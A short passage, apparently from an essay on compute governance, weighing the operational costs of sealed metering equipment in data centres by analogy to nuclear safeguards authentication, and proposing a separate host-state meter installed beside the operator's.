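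Sealed equipment could cause more trouble. Tolk and Merkle warn in *The impact of safeguards authentication measures on the facility operator* that nuclear authentication measures severely limit an operator's access to the equipment and can disrupt a plant. If a sealed meter fails at night, a data centre can't wait a week for an official to come and open it. The host state could avoid this by installing its own sealed meter beside the operator's, so the operator could repair its own equipment without touching the seal.
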